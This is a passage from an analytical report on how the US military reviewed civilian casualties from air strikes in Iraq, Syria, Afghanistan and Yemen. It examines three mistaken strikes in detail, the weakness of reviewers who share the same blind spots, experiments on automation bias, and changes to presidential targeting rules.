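Reviewers rejected more than half of the noncredible reports because they found no matching strike in their logs, or found several possible matches and too little detail to choose between them. They rejected about another quarter because the reports lacked basic information, such as a specific location. Some of these rejections were surely right, since the coalition was not the only force bombing Iraq and Syria. But the logs were incomplete, and reviewers sometimes missed places that were easy to find. GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* describes how reviewers abandoned a report of about 30 deaths in Siha, a neighbourhood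 of Mosul, because they could not find the neighbourhood, though reporters found it on Google Maps under the spelling "Sihah".

The label "noncredible" therefore covered both reports that reviewers had disproved and reports they could not check. In one monthly release, CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, listed 103 reports as noncredible because there was "insufficient information" to find otherwise. Anyone who used these labels to measure how well targeting worked would count unresolved reports as successes.

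When a report did match a strike, reviewers relied heavily on video, often only seconds or minutes of it. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a review by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon at the request of Congress, found that reviewers often rejected a report because military sources showed no sign of civilian casualties. When a strike hits a building, video that shows no bodies proves little. The RAND review cites a study of Afghanistan in 2010, where assessments from air video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases in which ground investigators later found them.

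The odds rule used earlier for rifles shows how little a reviewer should infer from video that shows no bodies. Suppose the other evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a strike killed civilians, which is odds of 3 to 2. If video misses such deaths 19 times in 21 and never shows deaths that did not happen, footage without bodies multiplies the odds by 19/21, or about 0.9. The probability falls only to 58 per cent. The report of civilian deaths is still more likely than not to be true, so a reviewer who rejects it is applying a stricter standard than the official one. If video missed only half of such deaths, the probability would fall to 43 per cent and the rejection would be justified. The 21 Afghan cases are too few to settle the exact miss rate, but they suggest that for collapsed buildings it is much closer to 19 in 21 than to half.

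Even when reviewers accepted that civilians had died, they seldom recorded why. The forms had no boxes for particular causes, and the few spaces for causes or lessons were mostly empty or redacted. Only about a quarter of the cases included any further review, recommendation or lesson. Many units also reviewed their own strikes. One special operations unit answered an allegation of up to nine deaths near Raqqa with a single paragraph, writing that it had checked its own attacks nearby and seen "no evidence of possible civilian casualties".

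### The causes that the records missed

Between late 2016 and June 2021, Times reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents in Iraq and Syria that the military had found credible, and about three dozen others that it had found noncredible or had not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, they located the exact impact area and found survivors and witnesses. They examined wreckage and checked names against death certificates, identity cards and hospital records. Khan told GIJN that she compared satellite images from before and after a strike and took care not to lead witnesses with information from the documents.

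The site visits gave a different account of why civilians had died than the military's records of credible cases did. The first two columns of figures come from those records and the last two from the sites.

| Factor | Share of cases in records | Share of casualties in records | Share of incidents at sites | Share of casualties at sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying civilians as fighters | 4% | not given | 17% | nearly a third |
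| Failing to detect civilians | about a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
| Secondary explosions, such as a bomb store blowing up | not given | nearly a third | not given | half |
| People entering the target area after the weapon was on its way | more than half | 10% | not given | not given |

The shares overlap because a strike could go wrong in several ways at once.

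If the visited sites were typical of the 216 credible cases, about 37 of those cases would have involved misidentification, but only about nine were recorded that way. On that assumption, only 24 per cent of misidentifications would have been recorded (4 per cent ÷ 17 per cent). For failures to detect civilians, the same calculation gives 54 per cent (20 per cent ÷ 37 per cent).

These estimates are rough. Khan does not state how many incidents the 17 per cent refers to. If it refers to the 35 sites with witnesses, it represents six incidents, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 34 per cent. The share of misidentifications caught could then be from about 12 to 60 per cent.

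The visited sites may not be typical either. Reporters needed an accurate location, safe access and surviving witnesses, all of which are easier to find at a bombed house in Mosul than on a rural road. They probably saw too few cases in which a passer-by had entered the target area, which would raise the share of every other cause. But this can explain only part of the gap. If the records were correct and the reporters had visited none of the passer-by cases, misidentification would account for about 4 of every 48 remaining cases, or 8 per cent, which is half the share they found. The chance of finding six or more misidentifications in 35 such cases would be about 7 per cent.

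Reporters may also have been drawn to the deadliest strikes, where misidentification was more common. It caused 17 per cent of the incidents but nearly a third of the casualties. But the calculation covers only cases that the military had accepted. The 216 would not include a misidentified strike that reviewers dismissed as noncredible, so the records may have captured less than 24 per cent.

Misidentification is probably the error most often missing from the records. When a pedestrian walks into the target area, anyone who reviews the video can see what went wrong. But when a crew is mistaken about who someone is, a reviewer who has only the crew's video and chat messages is likely to make the same mistake.

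### Selective labels

Statisticians call this kind of problem "selective labels". It arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have.

An air force has the same difficulty. If a drone crew watches a group of men and leaves them alone, nobody visits them afterwards to find out whether they were militants. The casualty files therefore can't be used to calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate, because they don't include the fighters whom crews let go or the civilians whom crews correctly left alone. The files could in principle give the predictive value, but only if reviewers examined every strike or a random sample. Reviewers mostly examined the strikes that someone had complained about.

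A 2018 study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff examined 191 credible incidents of civilian harm in the war against ISIS. Military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of them, yet reports from outsiders accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. If both figures refer to the same incidents, the 23 averaged about ten times as many casualties as the others. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing harm to a few people in the open or in vehicles, but much worse at noticing it inside buildings, where strikes tend to hurt more people.

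Complaints are also easier to make in some places than in others. Airwars told The Intercept (2021) that it had found no evidence that CENTCOM had ever reported civilian harm in Yemen unless journalists or charities had raised it first. In Barang, a hamlet in southern Afghanistan, most of the villagers Khan interviewed had never spoken to a journalist. The 15 households she visited had lost an average of five civilian relatives, mostly in airstrikes. The Pentagon's press releases mentioned none of the incidents. The households were not a random sample, but officials who waited for complaints would have learned nothing from any of them.

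Investigators can avoid this problem by choosing the strikes first and then finding out what happened at each. Khan and a sociologist had done this earlier for 103 airstrikes in one part of northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed a civilian, according to GIJN. That was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, which implies an official rate of about one in 155. The study counted all civilian deaths, not only those from misidentification, and one area can't represent a whole war. But areas would have to differ enormously to explain a 31-fold gap.

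### The 2018 study

The Joint Chiefs' study could have found such patterns from the inside. The chairman ordered it in December 2017, after news reports about rising civilian deaths, and the National Defense University completed it in April 2018. The Pentagon released a heavily redacted version in February 2019. Just Security described it as about two dozen pages long and narrow in scope. The study's first footnote excluded the questions of why civilian casualties had risen since 2015 and why the military's figures were so much lower than those of outside groups.

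According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, the review found that the process of positive identification had "sufficient guidance and structure" and so did not increase the risk to civilians. This conclusion does not follow, because people can apply a clear procedure correctly to bad evidence and still misidentify someone.

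Two members of the study group dissented in a footnote. Citing a 2013 Joint Staff report on Iraq and Afghanistan, they argued that misidentification was one of the main causes of civilian casualties. They wrote that the study had relied on interviews, and that military personnel "are generally unaware of misidentifications when they occur". They expected military reports to systematically undercount these errors because few American troops were on the ground to discover them.

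One dissenter, Larry Lewis, had earlier compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan. He told Khan that he had tried to analyse the casualty assessments together, but that the final report left out almost all of his findings. This is one participant's account, and the omitted findings have not been published, so outsiders can't judge whether there were good reasons to leave them out. The published study is consistent with his account. It drew mainly on interviews with assessment officers, who had noticed deaths from secondary explosions and from people entering the target area but had less to say about why most of the civilians died. Lewis also co-wrote the RAND review, so its criticisms are not fully independent of his.

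The study did recommend some useful changes. It proposed a "disputed" category for reports that the military could neither confirm nor rule out, a wider search area and time window for finding a matching strike, and review boards that would tell pilots, analysts and commanders what had gone wrong.

That last proposal addressed a serious weakness. McNerney and colleagues, who finished their research in 2021, were told that even the people involved in a strike often did not see the results of the investigation. Staff at one command said that lessons still did not reach other parts of the military in a way that reduced harm. Evidence was also easily lost as units rotated and systems changed. After the military replaced the software that stored strike videos from Iraq and Syria, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. A 2010 military study had reported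 that the data needed for learning did not exist in a usable form.

A strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows how a correct finding could get lost. US Africa Command announced the next day that the strike had killed five terrorists and no civilians. Later that month an internal assessment found credible evidence of two civilian deaths, but nobody properly reported it to headquarters, which learned of it almost a year later. In the meantime, senior leaders who were unaware of the finding told Congress that US forces had caused no civilian casualties in Africa. In 2025, after civil society groups supplied more information, the command re-examined the strike and acknowledged a third civilian victim, a teenage male.

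Some errors in the records made the military look worse. In 2021 the Pentagon told Congress that US forces were responsible for 11 older strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq and Syria. Airwars pointed out that allies had carried out most of them, and the Pentagon withdrew nine, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Wrongly Admitted Killing 21 Civilians in Iraq and Syria*. The Pentagon's report also omitted a confirmed case in Yemen. Mistakes in both directions suggest that poor record-keeping was part of the problem, along with any wish to hide deaths.

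### The military's reply

Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for CENTCOM, told Khan that the military investigates each credible case and tries to learn from its mistakes. He acknowledged that "confirmation bias is a real concern" and that there was more work to do. He also said that investigators might be unable to visit sites or interview people in hostile territory, and that ISIS hid among civilians and used them as human shields. An honest mistake made with the best available information, he said, was not in itself a reason for discipline.

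The point about access is fair. Times reporters could reach many sites only after ISIS had lost them, and soldiers could not have visited safely during the fighting. Limited access does not explain why investigators so seldom interviewed anyone, or why they did not go back once an area was safe. Urban's point about discipline is also reasonable, but a reviewer can record the cause of a mistake without punishing whoever made it, and the files recorded neither causes nor punishments.

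The military knew some causes well and still did not correct them. In more than half of the credible cases, people entered the target area after the crew had fired. One review, of a 2017 strike on a funeral in Mosul, noted that another surveillance aircraft could have given a wider view. But drones were scarce and the fighting moved quickly, so the military did not commit enough aircraft and these deaths continued.

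### When feedback worked

Many of the corrections the military made began with outsiders. In March 2017, US aircraft hit a school in Raqqa province that the military believed was full of ISIS fighters. Reviewers first found the reports of civilian deaths noncredible because no military photograph or video confirmed them. After Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission interviewed relatives and other local people, the military changed its finding to credible. At the sites the Times visited, the military's death tolls were roughly right where journalists or charities had already investigated on the ground. At the other sites it visited, the true toll was nearly double the official one.

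The military also found some errors itself. A 2017 review of its reporting procedures found 80 civilian casualties that it had failed to report over two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. reconsiders its responsibility for civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria*. In another case, a team of ten reconstructed three days of coalition strikes in Iraq to determine whether any had hit a particular building. Thorough inquiries were therefore possible when commanders thought them important enough.

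These cases led to corrected death counts, but correcting the way people choose targets is harder. The clearest example of that harder correction comes from Afghanistan. *Recounting the Dead* describes how General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, concluded in 2009 that civilian deaths were helping the Taliban and tightened the rules for using force. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* reports that a military team then studied how such deaths happened, and that McChrystal's successor asked the team to return and assess the successor's own efforts. McChrystal had a strategic reason to want the truth, and he had troops on the ground who could sometimes go and look. The CIA had few such people in Pakistan. Even so, the share of its strikes there that killed civilians fell sharply after 2009, so the agency may have learned from its mistakes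 in ways it has not made public.

New rules issued in December 2023 address several of the failures in the casualty files. According to the Department of War, reviewers must not have been directly involved in the strike, and are supposed to document the causes of harm and keep their records. The rules also address the misuse of empty video. A report now meets the standard if there is reason to believe that civilians were harmed, unless other information gives greater reason to believe that they were not.

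The first large test since then was the 2025 bombing campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The department acknowledged that three strikes had killed 153 civilians, far more than it had admitted in any earlier campaign there. Its reviewers visited none of the sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested, and they had not finished assessing 15 other incidents that charities had reported. The report also contains an unresolved error about a strike near Saada. Its table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, while the text gives 47 killed and 68 injured. If the text is right, the three strikes killed 132 civilians.

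## Why did human review not catch the mistakes?

The crew, analysts, a commander and sometimes a lawyer all consider a target before anyone fires. Official records of three strikes that killed civilians show in some detail what these people saw and what happened to their doubts. The strikes hit three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, a supposed explosives factory near Raqqa, Syria, in November 2016, and a car in Kabul in August 2021. The armed forces carried out all three, and each time they inferred from behaviour that strangers were enemies. These strikes are well documented because they went badly wrong, so they can show how review fails but not how often it does.

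### Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban bomb factory. They found the village deserted and intercepted radio calls telling Taliban fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of a gunship spotted three vehicles driving south. "Those vehicles are bad," replied the team's air controller, who directed aircraft from the ground. He added that they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, quotes this exchange from the transcript and points out that the only connection between the vehicles and the radio calls was that they were in the same area.

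A drone crew in Nevada took over from the gunship to look for weapons. When the crew could see none, the pilot said that Afghans had lately been wrapping them in their clothes "so you can't PID it" (positively identify it). He treated not seeing a rifle as a sign that one was hidden. A search can't test whether a man is a fighter if both results count against him. If seeing a rifle makes it more likely that he is one, looking properly and not seeing a rifle must make it less likely.

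Image analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video. They could type messages to the drone crew but could not talk to the controller in Afghanistan, so the crew decided what to tell him. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the morning from the Army's roughly 2,000-page investigation file.

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the crew told the controller |
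|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible rifle on a man in the pickup | A possible rifle |
| 05:36–05:38 | One child, then two children, near another vehicle | "Two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helping a child into that vehicle | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew thought it saw a scuffle in the pickup |
| 07:10 | The vehicles were leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the troops | Nothing |
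| 07:38–07:40 | Two possible children, by the crew's account, then one adolescent | "Two possible children", then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The pilot immediately relayed the report of a possible rifle, but the report of a child annoyed him, and he asked why the screeners were so quick to call children but not a rifle. He later told investigators that he added "possible" when the crew was unsure of a screener's call. Each small change made an attack easier to justify. At 07:38 the crew estimated that the children were about 12 without asking the screeners, who then agreed to "adolescents". The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

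The pilot also defended his handling of the screeners' 07:10 message. He thought the safest assumption for the troops was that the vehicles were circling round to attack them. Soldiers could have died if a real attack had been overlooked. That risk justified continuing to watch the vehicles and having helicopters ready, but not withholding the screeners' view from the people deciding whether to fire.

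The reported threat also grew as information moved up the chain of command. At 05:36 the log at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar recorded 43 to 55 people in two groups "carrying weapons", although the crew had reported only one possible rifle. The ground commander then asked for helicopters as a precaution, but by the time his request reached the helicopter base, it had become a call for help from troops already in a firefight. The pilots, who could not see the drone's video, took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban, in trucks with heavy weapons, were closing in on the team.

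One reviewer who came to the video late saw the problem. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer, reached the Kandahar operations room shortly after 08:00 and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. The answer was 12.8 km, and the vehicles were driving away. He told his commander that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent. He also reasoned that if the screeners could recognise a child on such poor video, the child must be fairly young. His commander agreed to send Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

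The ground commander did not know about this plan and had decided to attack. He later insisted that he had told headquarters in Kandahar, but an officer there insisted that they would have stopped him if they had known. The Army could not determine who was right because its transcripts of his reports ended at 06:50. At 08:46 two other helicopters destroyed the vehicles.

Colonel Gus Benton, a more senior officer at Bagram air base, had looked at the same video and reached the opposite conclusion. He believed the vehicles were approaching the team, so he called Kandahar to press for a strike. When an investigator later pointed out that a symbol on the screen showed the vehicles' direction, Benton said he had missed it.

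The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. The Army's investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while the victims' elders counted 23. The Army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

The Army's report found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). General McChrystal punished six officers. But the investigators found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force.

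Holder argues that the rules were part of the problem. The crew spent the morning looking for the facts that the rules required for an attack, which were weapons, adult males and threatening movement, and never seriously asked whether the passengers might be civilians. This is a convincing reading of the transcript, though Holder accepts that one case cannot show that such behaviour is common. It is less convincing as a criticism of legal rules in general, because Cowan applied the same rules, asked whether the available facts were enough to permit a strike, and advised against one.

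### The cotton gin near Raqqa, 2016

In November 2016 a special operations task force learned of a suspected ISIS bomb factory in a village north of Raqqa. Khan uses the military's own review to describe the strike that followed. Operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into bombs. Two trucks carrying a dozen men left the compound, passed through ISIS checkpoints, stopped at a building linked to earlier ISIS activity and came back.

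Aircraft hit one of the trucks, and the operators thought they saw secondary explosions, a sign that the truck was carrying explosives. They used the apparent explosions and the white bags to get approval for attacks on three buildings.

The review contradicted nearly all of this. Analysts who re-examined the images found no ammonium nitrate. The apparent secondary explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and one of the two people who fled after the attack was a child. Images covering six months suggested that the compound was "more likely a cotton gin", a factory that separates cotton fibre from its seeds.

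The checkpoints should have counted for very little, because a cotton truck would also have had to pass them in territory that ISIS controlled. The secondary explosions were potentially much better evidence. Only a truck carrying explosives should produce one, so the absence of a secondary explosion would have been a reason to doubt the original report. But the operators expected an explosion, mistook a flash of light for one, and then used the mistaken sighting to justify the next attacks. Anyone who reviewed the request would have seen several pieces of evidence that appeared to agree, although the same expectation had shaped at least two of them.

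Even after the review, the task force defended the gin as a legitimate target, citing a news report that ISIS controlled three-quarters of Syrian cotton production. But officers had approved the attack for a different reason. Hitting a source of income is much less urgent than hitting a bomb factory, so the possible harm to people inside should have weighed more heavily.

In January 2017, the coalition said publicly only that a strike on "ISIL-held buildings" had unintentionally killed two civilians. Airwars, which reproduces the statement, found local reports of at least nine civilian deaths, most of them in one family. The military's reviewers had found the misidentification but recommended no further investigation, and the public statement did not mention it.

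### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport. Officials then received intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that three days after the bombing, analysts watched a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

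The military watched Ahmadi for about eight hours. The Intercept (2021) reported that picking up a laptop bag and driving a Corolla, a common car in Afghanistan, seem to have counted against him. Analysts also wrongly concluded that a package loaded into the car contained explosives, according to Green Left's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023). A drone missile then killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that nobody noticed a child just before the launch.

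Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). His report is classified, so outsiders know his findings only from a summary and a press briefing. He told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. In remarks quoted by Janes, he said the mistake was probably the inference that the intelligence referred to that particular house and car.

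Said blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence to support what one already believes. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he called the strike "an honest mistake" and found no criminal negligence.

Long surveillance can make this bias worse. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 50 that a car's driver is the bomber he is looking for. He then watches the driver do ten ordinary things, such as carrying a bag, that innocent drivers do just as often as bombers. The odds should still be 1 to 50 at the end of the day. But if he treats each act as one and a half times as likely to come from a bomber, the ten acts together will multiply his odds by about 58, and he will think it slightly more likely than not that he has found the bomber.

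Fear of another bombing put the people involved under great pressure, and a military spokesman told Khan that urgent threats can lead to tragic decisions. But urgency does not fully explain misidentification, which was just as common in strikes the military had planned far in advance, at the sites her newspaper visited in Iraq and Syria. In one case, the military mistook men on motorcycles for attackers because they were riding "in formation", which it took as the "signature" of an imminent attack.

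US Central Command first announced that the Kabul strike had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport, then admitted its mistake on 17 September. It had also begun an investigation, which it never completed. The New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages of it through a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Common Dreams concluded from the file that officials had known the strike had probably killed civilians and had lied about it. But the false announcement might also have resulted from the poor communication that Said described, and an unfinished, redacted file is weak evidence of what any particular official knew.

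### Why extra reviewers added so little protection

A second reviewer helps only if he tends to catch what the first one missed. Suppose crews propose 100 strikes on misidentified people, and the first reviewer misses 20 of the mistakes. If the second reviewer is just as good and makes his mistakes independently, he will miss 20 per cent of those 20, so four wrong strikes go ahead. But if he watches the same video and has heard the same description, he is likely to be fooled by the same cases. If he misses 80 per cent of those 20, 16 wrong strikes go ahead.

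The difference would not show up if somebody tested the reviewers separately. The second reviewer could miss 16 of the 20 mistakes that fooled his colleague and only four of the other 80, which would give him the same record of 80 catches in 100. The general rule for two equally good reviewers is:

share of errors that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the share of mistakes that each reviewer misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *m* is 0.2, two reviewers both miss the same 4 per cent of mistakes if *r* is zero and the same 16 per cent if *r* is 0.75.

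Adding more people helps surprisingly little if each of them misses 80 per cent of the mistakes that got past everyone before.

| Number of reviewers | Wrong strikes per 100 if reviewers are independent | Wrong strikes per 100 if each later reviewer misses 80% of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 8.2 |
| 9 | less than 0.0001 | 3.4 |

It takes nine reviewers who share the same blind spots to do better than two independent ones. A commander may not realise this, because nine approvals look far more reassuring than two. By the odds rule used earlier, a second approval from an independent reviewer can multiply the odds that a target is genuine by up to 5 (1 ÷ 0.2), while one from a reviewer who shares his colleague's blind spots can multiply them by at most 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

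The drone crew, the screeners, staff at the Kandahar and Bagram headquarters and another special operations unit all watched the Uruzgan vehicles on video from the same camera. Most of them had also heard that the passengers were probably Taliban. Reviewers' mistakes would be strongly correlated under these conditions, although the 80 per cent figure is invented and nobody has measured the real one.

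Cowan and the screeners drew better conclusions from the shared video than the crew did, but their doubts never reached the ground commander, so the shared video was not the only problem. The calculation assumes that catching a mistake is enough to stop a strike, but a good reviewer whose warnings go unheard can be almost as little use as one who repeats his colleague's mistakes. If only half of an independent second reviewer's warnings got through, he would stop eight of the 20 remaining wrong strikes instead of 16, and 12 would go ahead.

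### Experiments with machine advice

In all three strikes, people supplied the misleading first label. Software can now supply such labels, and it is unclear whether people would check them any better. They might accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

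Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an early experiment on this question in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published it in 2024. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

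After each answer, participants usually received a suggestion and could change their minds. The experimenters chose at random whether the suggestion was right, and described its source as either an AI or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still being tested. In the full sample, people were more likely to switch answers when they believed the source was well tested. Over-reliance on AI also varied with experience in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

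In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Kahn and colleagues call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

| Result | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
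| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |
| Rate of switching when the source was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Rate of switching when the source was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

After adjusting for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex (second row), the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to either group, so the participants' mistakes seem to have had more to do with taking advice in general than with any special trust in AI.

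The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may have protected the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The comparison group took part three years earlier, before AI chatbots were in wide use, and most of its members were probably not American. The cadets were also much better at the task than the comparison group, whose score of 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers was barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

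It is usually sensible to trust a well-tested source more. This did not help the cadets in the experiment, because the source described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one, and they had no way to check the description. Being told that a system has passed its tests can make people less inclined to question what follows, as the opening label did in Uruzgan.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials analysed, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure may greatly exaggerate algorithm aversion. The researchers write that they counted only easy rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 easy rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it appears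 to have kept rounds in which the AI and the cadet already agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem would make the table's second row understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because people who were already wrong could not switch to the AI's mistake.

The design may also make people look more independent than they would be in an operations room. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst whose software has already marked a building or a man as suspicious starts with the machine's answer, much as the drone crew started with the controller's. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a system that armed forces had bought would presumably be right more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review that found people make more automation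 errors when the machine is consistently accurate, because they get used to trusting it.

The experiment tested cadets, so it does not show whether trained crews would do better or worse. An experienced analyst may know how a particular system tends to fail, but may also have seen it succeed hundreds of times and so trust it more. The cadets worked alone for a few seconds on each aircraft, with nobody's life at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. They could not spend four hours building up a story about the same three vehicles, or soften a colleague's warning before passing it on. The experiment also tested only whether people accept wrong advice, not whether they overlook a danger that the software does not flag, such as children in a house it has marked as empty.

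## What did legal and political oversight change?

Everyone who reviewed the Uruzgan, Raqqa and Kabul strikes beforehand belonged to the armed forces that carried them out. The main outside checks came from presidents, who wrote rules for strikes, and from the courts and Congress.

### The 2013 guidance

In May 2013 Obama approved the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance. It applied outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities", which the administration later defined as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*. The rules therefore left out the wars in which the US dropped most of its bombs. The public did not see a redacted copy until August 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for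 it.

Before a lethal strike, officials needed "near certainty" that a lawful target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. They also had to judge that:

- the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans
- capture was not feasible
- the local government could not or would not deal with the threat
- no other reasonable alternative existed.

Signature strikes remained possible. One section covered "terrorist targets other than identified" high-value terrorists. The unredacted examples are car bombs and explosives stores, but one redaction comes just before the word "property", so the category probably included people too. An agency that wanted this authority had to explain why it was necessary and describe the types of target. Once the president approved its plan, the agency nominated individual targets through the process the plan set out.

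Named people received much more scrutiny than unnamed targets. The agency had to write a profile that noted gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and the National Counterterrorism Center assessed it. Senior officials from several departments then considered any credible information that cast doubt on the case, and they reviewed each name every year. Unless the redacted passages contain similar steps for unnamed targets, the rules required the least outside review for the targets whose classification was weakest.

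The test for protecting non-combatants also depended on the judgement it was supposed to check, because the guidance defined a non-combatant as anyone who was not a lawful target. A crew that wrongly decided five men belonged to al-Qaeda could be near certain that no non-combatants were present. The test protected people the crew recognised as bystanders but did little for those it had mistaken for fighters. It could also fail when civilians were out of sight, as Weinstein and Lo Porto were before the January 2015 strike.

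The "near certainty" standard had no numerical threshold, so it is hard to judge how well it worked. On the government's figures for 2016, given earlier, 98 per cent of strikes killed no non-combatants. On the Bureau's figures for the same year, the share was perhaps only 88 per cent, if each death it recorded occurred in a separate strike.

It is also unclear how far the rules bound the CIA. Currier wrote that the rules reportedly did not apply to its strikes. In 2015, the Wall Street Journal described a narrower exemption, under which the agency did not have to show an imminent threat to Americans before striking in Pakistan. The president could approve exceptions for anyone. According to its final section, the guidance gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

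After 2013, strikes in Pakistan and Yemen became rarer and killed civilians less often, as Currier notes. But in Pakistan the number of strikes and the share that killed civilians had already been falling for several years, so the guidance may have helped continue the decline there but can't have started it.

### Later presidents

The rules depended on presidents choosing to keep them. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced them with guidance for counterterrorism operations abroad (White House, 2017). Butz writes that the guidance let lower-ranking officials approve strikes and dropped high-level vetting, although regional commands still carried out planning and legal reviews.

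The New York Times reported in 2021 that some of the plans for particular countries kept the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm women and children, but required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. An unknown man had less protection because of his age and sex. This was the closest a known written rule came to the disputed "military-age male" criterion, although it lowered the protection for men and did not make them targets.

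President Joe Biden suspended Trump's rules when he took office in January 2021. In October 2022 he replaced them with a policy that restored the near-certainty standard and required his approval to add a suspect to the list of people to be killed or captured. Trump loosened the rules again in 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel described lower approval levels for lethal force and broader categories of targets. The changes coincided with new campaigns in Yemen, the Caribbean and Iran, so casualty totals alone can't show the effect of the looser rules.

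### The duty to report deaths

In July 2016 Obama signed an order that applied more widely. It required agencies to review or investigate incidents that harmed civilians and to consider information from all relevant sources, including outside groups. It also required the Director of National Intelligence to publish yearly totals of strikes outside active war zones and of the combatants and non-combatants they killed. Those totals included CIA strikes without identifying them as the CIA's.

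This requirement produced one annual report, for 2016. The Trump administration let the next deadline pass and in March 2019 revoked the requirement, calling it superfluous because Congress had passed its own reporting law. But that law, Section 1057, covers only the armed forces. Since 2019, the government has not had to include the CIA's strikes in any public count. The rest of Obama's order is still in force.

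The surviving report is more useful in one respect. It lists separate incidents, which outsiders can compare with their own records, while the intelligence director's report gave only totals. When Airwars made this comparison, it found that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for its allies' strikes.

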